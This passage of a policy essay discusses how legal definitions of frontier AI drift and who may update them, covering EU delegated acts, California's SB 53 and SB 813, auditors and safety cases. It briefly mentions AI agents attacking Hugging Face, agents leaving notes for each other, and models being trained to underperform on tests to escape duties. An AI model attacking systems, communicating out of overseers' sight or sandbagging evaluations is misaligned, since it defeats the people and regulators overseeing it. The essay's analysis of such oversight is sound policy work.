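For narrow dangers, naming the capability avoids the problem of shifting meaning. Whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen doesn't depend on how society feels about machines. People may get the answer wrong, and better tests may correct them, but the law's meaning stays the same. The externalist account fits "intelligence" only loosely, but it is much more convincing here.

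Research automation is different, because its measures depend on words like "lead" and "human input". As engineers get used to AI writing code, they may stop thinking of coding as research and count only the choice of ideas. A company that estimated in August that its model led 26 percent of its research might then put the figure at 10 percent a year later, even if the model was doing the same work. This would be an example of the AI effect distorting a safety measurement. An evaluator could detect it by having raters rescore a sample of old tasks every year.

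The meaning of "superintelligence" is at least as likely to shift, because the term compares machines with people, and people with AI assistants can do more each year. OpenAI intends to raise its limits as human capabilities grow. A law that did the same would have to specify whether human capabilities include what people can do with a chatbot.

A legislature can prevent most of this drift by naming one version of one test and a score, but such a law could quickly become useless. If a law in March 2026 had imposed duties on any model that scored above 50 percent on ARC-AGI-3, it would have covered no model that month and Astra by September. A few generations later it might cover nearly every new model, including harmless ones. Developers could also train models to do well on the test, or to do badly if a low score meant fewer duties. Someone would then have to choose a new test, and that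 choice would determine which models the law covers.

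## Who may change the definition, and how quickly?

Any test or number in a law on advanced AI will need replacing, so legislators must also decide who may replace it. California's expert group on frontier AI, quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*, wanted thresholds that are "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification". But an official who can quickly tighten a threshold can usually loosen it as fast, so it matters what evidence the official needs and who can overrule the decision.

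### What the European Commission can change

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must amend the compute threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does this by *delegated act*, a measure that the legislature empowers the Commission to adopt and that may change only non-essential parts of a law. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can then veto the measure within three months, or within six if either extends the deadline. A company could also ask the EU's courts to annul the act.

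The Commission had not used this power by 27 July 2026, when the European Commission's *Article 51* still gave the threshold as 10^25. Its research centre had worked for ten months with outside experts, who produced six reports, including one on compute thresholds, according to the European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025). In July 2025 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief national governments that September on plans for an update, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported.

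One difficulty may be that there is evidence for both raising and lowering the limit. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register asked the Commission to raise it quickly to 10^26. A comment quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that many models were probably above the limit already, which favours raising it. The same comment noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, which favours lowering it. The phrase "when necessary" also lets the Commission put off choosing, because it would be hard to prove in court that an update had become necessary.

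The Commission can designate a single model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. It applies criteria from an annex to the Act, such as the model's size, test results and number of users, and can amend those criteria by delegated act. Developers can contest the result under Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. The burden of proof is on the developer if the model is above the compute limit and on the Commission if it is below. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission doesn't seem to have designated any model below the limit.

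Guidelines are the Commission's quickest instrument, and it uses them often. In May 2026 it published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Guidelines do not bind the courts, but few companies will ignore the regulator's reading of the law. In 2025 the Commission raised its indicator for general-purpose models tenfold between the draft and the final guidelines, without a vote in any parliament. A company that disagrees with a guideline usually has to wait for the Commission to act against it before arguing the point in court.

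### The EU's timetable and the pace of new models

The table shows the Act's main dates beside the growth of the largest training run. The growth figures are based on an assumed fourfold increase each year, the rate Heim and Koessler gave for leading models. The figures for 2027 and 2028 are projections.

| Date | Step | Largest training run (April 2021 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 1 |
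| June 2024 | The EU adopts it | About 80 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models | About 380 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | About 1,500 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | About 9,600 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products | About 24,000 |

The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add such a chapter during the negotiations. The 10^25 limit dates from late 2023. On the same assumption, the largest training run grew about 40-fold between then and August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face a few weeks before that, and GPT-6 Astra came out a month after it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026)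 reports that the Commission could now demand access to frontier models, but that the unit for evaluating them had 36 staff.

The last two dates in the table are later than originally planned. The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The EU postponed both in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. According to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, two problems behind the amendment were that member states had been slow to appoint authorities and that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow did not exist yet.

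Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gave itself more time. One argument for waiting is that companies can't follow standards that nobody has written. But a person wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software has to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

The Omnibus also shows how fast the EU can amend a law when it faces a deadline. The process took just over eight months from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025. A delegated act could be quicker, but only if the Commission decides to adopt one. Legislators also used the Omnibus to ban, from 2 December 2026, apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. They didn't have to revise the definition of AI to add this ban because it names a specific harm.

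### California's yearly review

Under SB 53, officials can only recommend a new definition. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consult academics, companies and the open-source community, consider federal and international thresholds, and favour definitions that are simple and that outsiders can verify. A company has little to challenge in court, because a recommendation changes nobody's duties.

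In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no report from the review as filed, and the first is due in a few weeks. The department can still consider the attack on Hugging Face and the release of Astra, but both happened after public comments closed on 1 June, so the public could not submit comments based on them.

Even a prompt legislature would need most of a year to act. A new definition passed in September 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. If efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, a given capability would by then need only a third to a sixth of the compute it needed when the department reported. The vetoed SB 1047 would have been faster because, according to LegiPlex, it required an agency to update the definition by regulation every year. For a law that mainly requires disclosure, keeping the decision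 with elected legislators is probably worth a year's delay, but the delay would be harder to defend if the law were meant to stop a dangerous training run.

### Rules that expire

An expiry date, or *sunset clause*, forces legislators to reconsider a rule. In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic rifles for ten years, defining many of them by features such as bayonet mounts. Manufacturers removed the features and sold very similar rifles. Congress could have written a better definition in 2004, but it failed to agree and the ban lapsed.

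A deadlock could therefore end the rule, and AI companies would have reason to prefer one if the compute limit disappeared without a vote. A legislature could reduce this danger by choosing a different default. If a limit of 10^26 fell automatically to 10^25 unless legislators voted for something else, the companies would want them to vote.

American drug law lets an official restrict a new drug quickly but temporarily. Chemists can alter a banned drug slightly so that the list no longer covers it, much as a developer can train a model to stay just below a limit. The Attorney General can therefore add a new drug to the most restricted list after 30 days' notice, if necessary to avoid an imminent hazard. The listing lapses after two years, or three with an extension, unless the government completes the full procedure. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of this power in 1991. An AI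 regulator could use a similar power to cover a newly discovered capability while legislators or scientists considered it properly.

Existing AI laws make little use of expiry dates. The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts runs for five years from August 2024, but it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. An early version of California's SB 813, described in BillTrack50's *CA SB813*, would have appointed private regulators for renewable three-year terms, but the enacted law has no fixed term.

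### Agencies, courts and standards bodies

In the United States, an agency that updates a definition can now expect closer scrutiny from judges. For forty years, under the *Chevron* precedent, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The case arose because a federal agency made herring fishermen pay for the monitors it required on their boats, although the statute didn't clearly specify who should pay. A law that puts evaluators inside AI companies should specify who pays for them.

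If Congress told an agency to oversee "frontier models" without defining the term, a developer could challenge the agency's reading in court, and under *Loper Bright* the court would not have to defer to the agency. But the decision also recognises that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term. Letting an agency set the compute threshold, for a stated purpose and within stated limits, should therefore be much safer legally than leaving the term undefined. The decision concerns federal agencies, so it would not directly limit a Californian one.

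The decision doesn't resolve an older objection, that unelected officials shouldn't make law. An agency that can redefine "frontier model" can impose duties on companies that no legislator meant to cover. The usual reply is that the legislature makes the important choices and leaves the technical ones to officials. Congress could, for example, allow an agency to set the limit anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27. An agency that started at 10^26 and lowered the limit to keep covering the same capability would reach the bottom of the range in roughly one to two years, at the efficiency gains assumed above. It would then have to ask Congress for a new range, which is a reasonable compromise if Congress acts on the request. The EU's veto over delegated acts serves a similar purpose, though it only allows legislators to block a bad update and gives them no way to make one that is overdue.

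Standards bodies are less directly accountable to voters. For high-risk systems, the EU relies on European standards organisations to turn duties such as "robustness" into technical specifications. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Committees of experts, many of them from industry, write the standards by consensus. These experts have knowledge that officials lack, but reaching consensus is slow, and the missing standards were one reason for the postponement to 2027 and 2028.

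### Private auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 expressly doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that companies must now have audits. The bill's author calls the framework voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

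The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* shows how auditors could keep rules up to date. A state agency designates the auditors, called "independent verification organizations", and each proposes its own tests and methods for judging risk. An auditor can replace an outdated test without waiting for the legislature, but it must describe its methods to the state every year. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an auditor that is incompetent or has a conflict of interest. A company may pay its auditor the market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. If someone later sues a developer, the fact that it was audited counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This gives companies some reason to volunteer for an audit.

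The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405*, auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months after the audit. The final version has no waiting period, so the hope of a job offer could still compromise an auditor's independence.

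Neither system is operating. The agency has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies under SB 813, although Newsom ordered it in September to implement both laws faster. In November, the experts he appointed went further, calling for the state to license auditors, have the power to revoke their licences, and set baseline standards itself. They also want compulsory testing throughout training, development and deployment.

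Compulsory audits need competent auditors, who may be hard to find. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reviewed a proposed framework for frontier AI and warned that the framework's audits relied on methods and certified assessors that "do not yet exist" and would take years to develop. If a legislature makes audits compulsory before then, companies may buy certificates from whoever is available.

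### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can notice a danger nobody has defined. An evaluator who reads internal messages and watches training runs could report that agents had begun to leave notes for each other, even if no statute covered that behavior. But a report has legal consequences only if someone has the power to act on it, and the company will want a chance to answer first. A law would need to give the evaluator a way to report to the regulator and give the company a short time to reply.

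So far, access depends on the companies' consent. Newsom's September order asked his experts to consider requiring frontier companies to keep a designated auditor on site, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). A British case shows why a government might require access. Anthropic decided not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, which Mondaq describes as a first for a major model. The institute could not require Anthropic to submit the model because its testing is voluntary.

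Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also start to see things the company's way. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis and found its staff too deferential to them. Rotating staff helps, and the American nuclear regulator limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant. Rotation may be harder in AI, where few people have the necessary skills and the companies can pay them far more.

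### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer has to explain why a disaster won't happen, so the regulator doesn't need a complete list of dangerous capabilities. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An operator can't run a platform until the regulator has accepted its case.

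An AI developer might claim, for example, that agents in its hacking tests cannot harm outsiders. It would have to divide this into smaller claims: the test network has no connection to the internet, monitors would detect an attempt to leave, and staff could stop the agents in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of an attack by hired experts. Requiring such evidence could catch mistakes like Anthropic's misconfigured tests, because the company would have had to show that its models had no internet access instead of assuming it.

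It becomes harder to argue that a model is safe as models improve. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would contain it, or that it can be trusted not to try. For a weak model, the developer only needs to show inability, which testers can check fairly well. For a model like Astra, the developer would have to rely on controls or trust, for which the evidence is much poorer.

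Safety cases still require some definitions. Everyone can recognise an oil platform, but a legislature would have to decide which AI models need a safety case. Compute or spending could serve as a first filter too. Someone also has to decide how safe is safe enough. A developer could appeal against a refusal, but judges would struggle to assess the technical argument themselves.

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a regulator to accept a safety case before a company trains a model. The closest equivalent is the EU's voluntary code of practice, whose signatories agree to explain why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. Experience in other industries shows that safety cases can also be treated as paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety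 case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. AI developers could easily make the same assumption about a family of models that has not yet caused a disaster.

### Can companies know the rules in advance?

People should be able to find out what the law requires before they act, and a definition that officials can change makes this harder. Suppose a developer plans a five-month training run of 8 × 10^25 operations to stay below California's limit. If the limit falls to 5 × 10^25 in the third month, the developer has already spent a lot of money on a plan that was lawful when it started.

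Legislators could apply the threshold that was in force when a training run began, and require developers only to notify the regulator of runs already under way when it changes. Developers might then rush to start runs before a change, so the time between announcing it and applying it should be short. A regulator could also give binding answers in advance, as tax authorities do for unusual transactions. Companies deserve more certainty when the penalties are heavier. They can cope with an unexpected duty to file a report, but nobody should face prison under a threshold that changed only recently.

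### Who will lobby the people making the updates?

Updates also give companies more chances to lobby. Few voters will follow a dispute over a technical threshold, while the companies affected will send their best engineers. California's SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, along with safety experts. Competitors may expose each other's self-serving proposals, but they all gain from lighter rules. A small public staff will also depend on the companies for much of its information.

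Publicity is a partial remedy for industry capture. California's Department of Technology may publish the comments it receives with their authors' names, so readers can see who asked for which limit. The state could also choose some of its experts from people with no financial ties to the industry. A fixed definition doesn't prevent capture, because companies that benefit from an outdated limit only have to stop the legislature from changing it, which is usually easier than getting a new law passed.

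### When the standard moves along with the technology

Discretion is most useful when the technology has changed but everyone still agrees on what the law is meant to prevent. If a new method makes a model trained with 10^24 operations as dangerous as one trained with 10^26 used to be, an official can lower the threshold to restore the law's original coverage.

The official's judgment may also change. Under the AI Act, the Commission has to assess whether a model has "high impact capabilities". An official who thought in 2026 that finding unknown software flaws was a high-impact capability might consider it routine by 2029 because many models could do it. This is the AI effect again, this time in the regulator's judgment. Removing a number from the law takes a visible decision, but an official can relax a verbal standard by not designating the next model. SB 53 builds in some of this change,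 because the department has to keep the definition of a frontier model fitted to models "at the frontier" as the frontier moves.

Revising a definition can add to the confusion. Sun and colleagues found that the OECD's successive definitions of AI models and systems compounded the ambiguities of earlier ones. Old versions also remain in other laws. The definition that Congress enacted in 2020 still refers to "human-defined objectives", while SB 813 uses the OECD's later phrase about explicit or implicit objectives. A developer in California can therefore face two official definitions of "artificial intelligence", one federal and one state.

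Letting officials change the numbers and tests in the definition is safer if the legislature decides which harms the definition is meant to prevent. At each update, officials could apply the old and new rules to the same list of models and publish which models enter or leave the category and why. Improved defences against a model could justify removing it, but if it left only because people had grown used to it, the legislature would have good reason to overrule the change.
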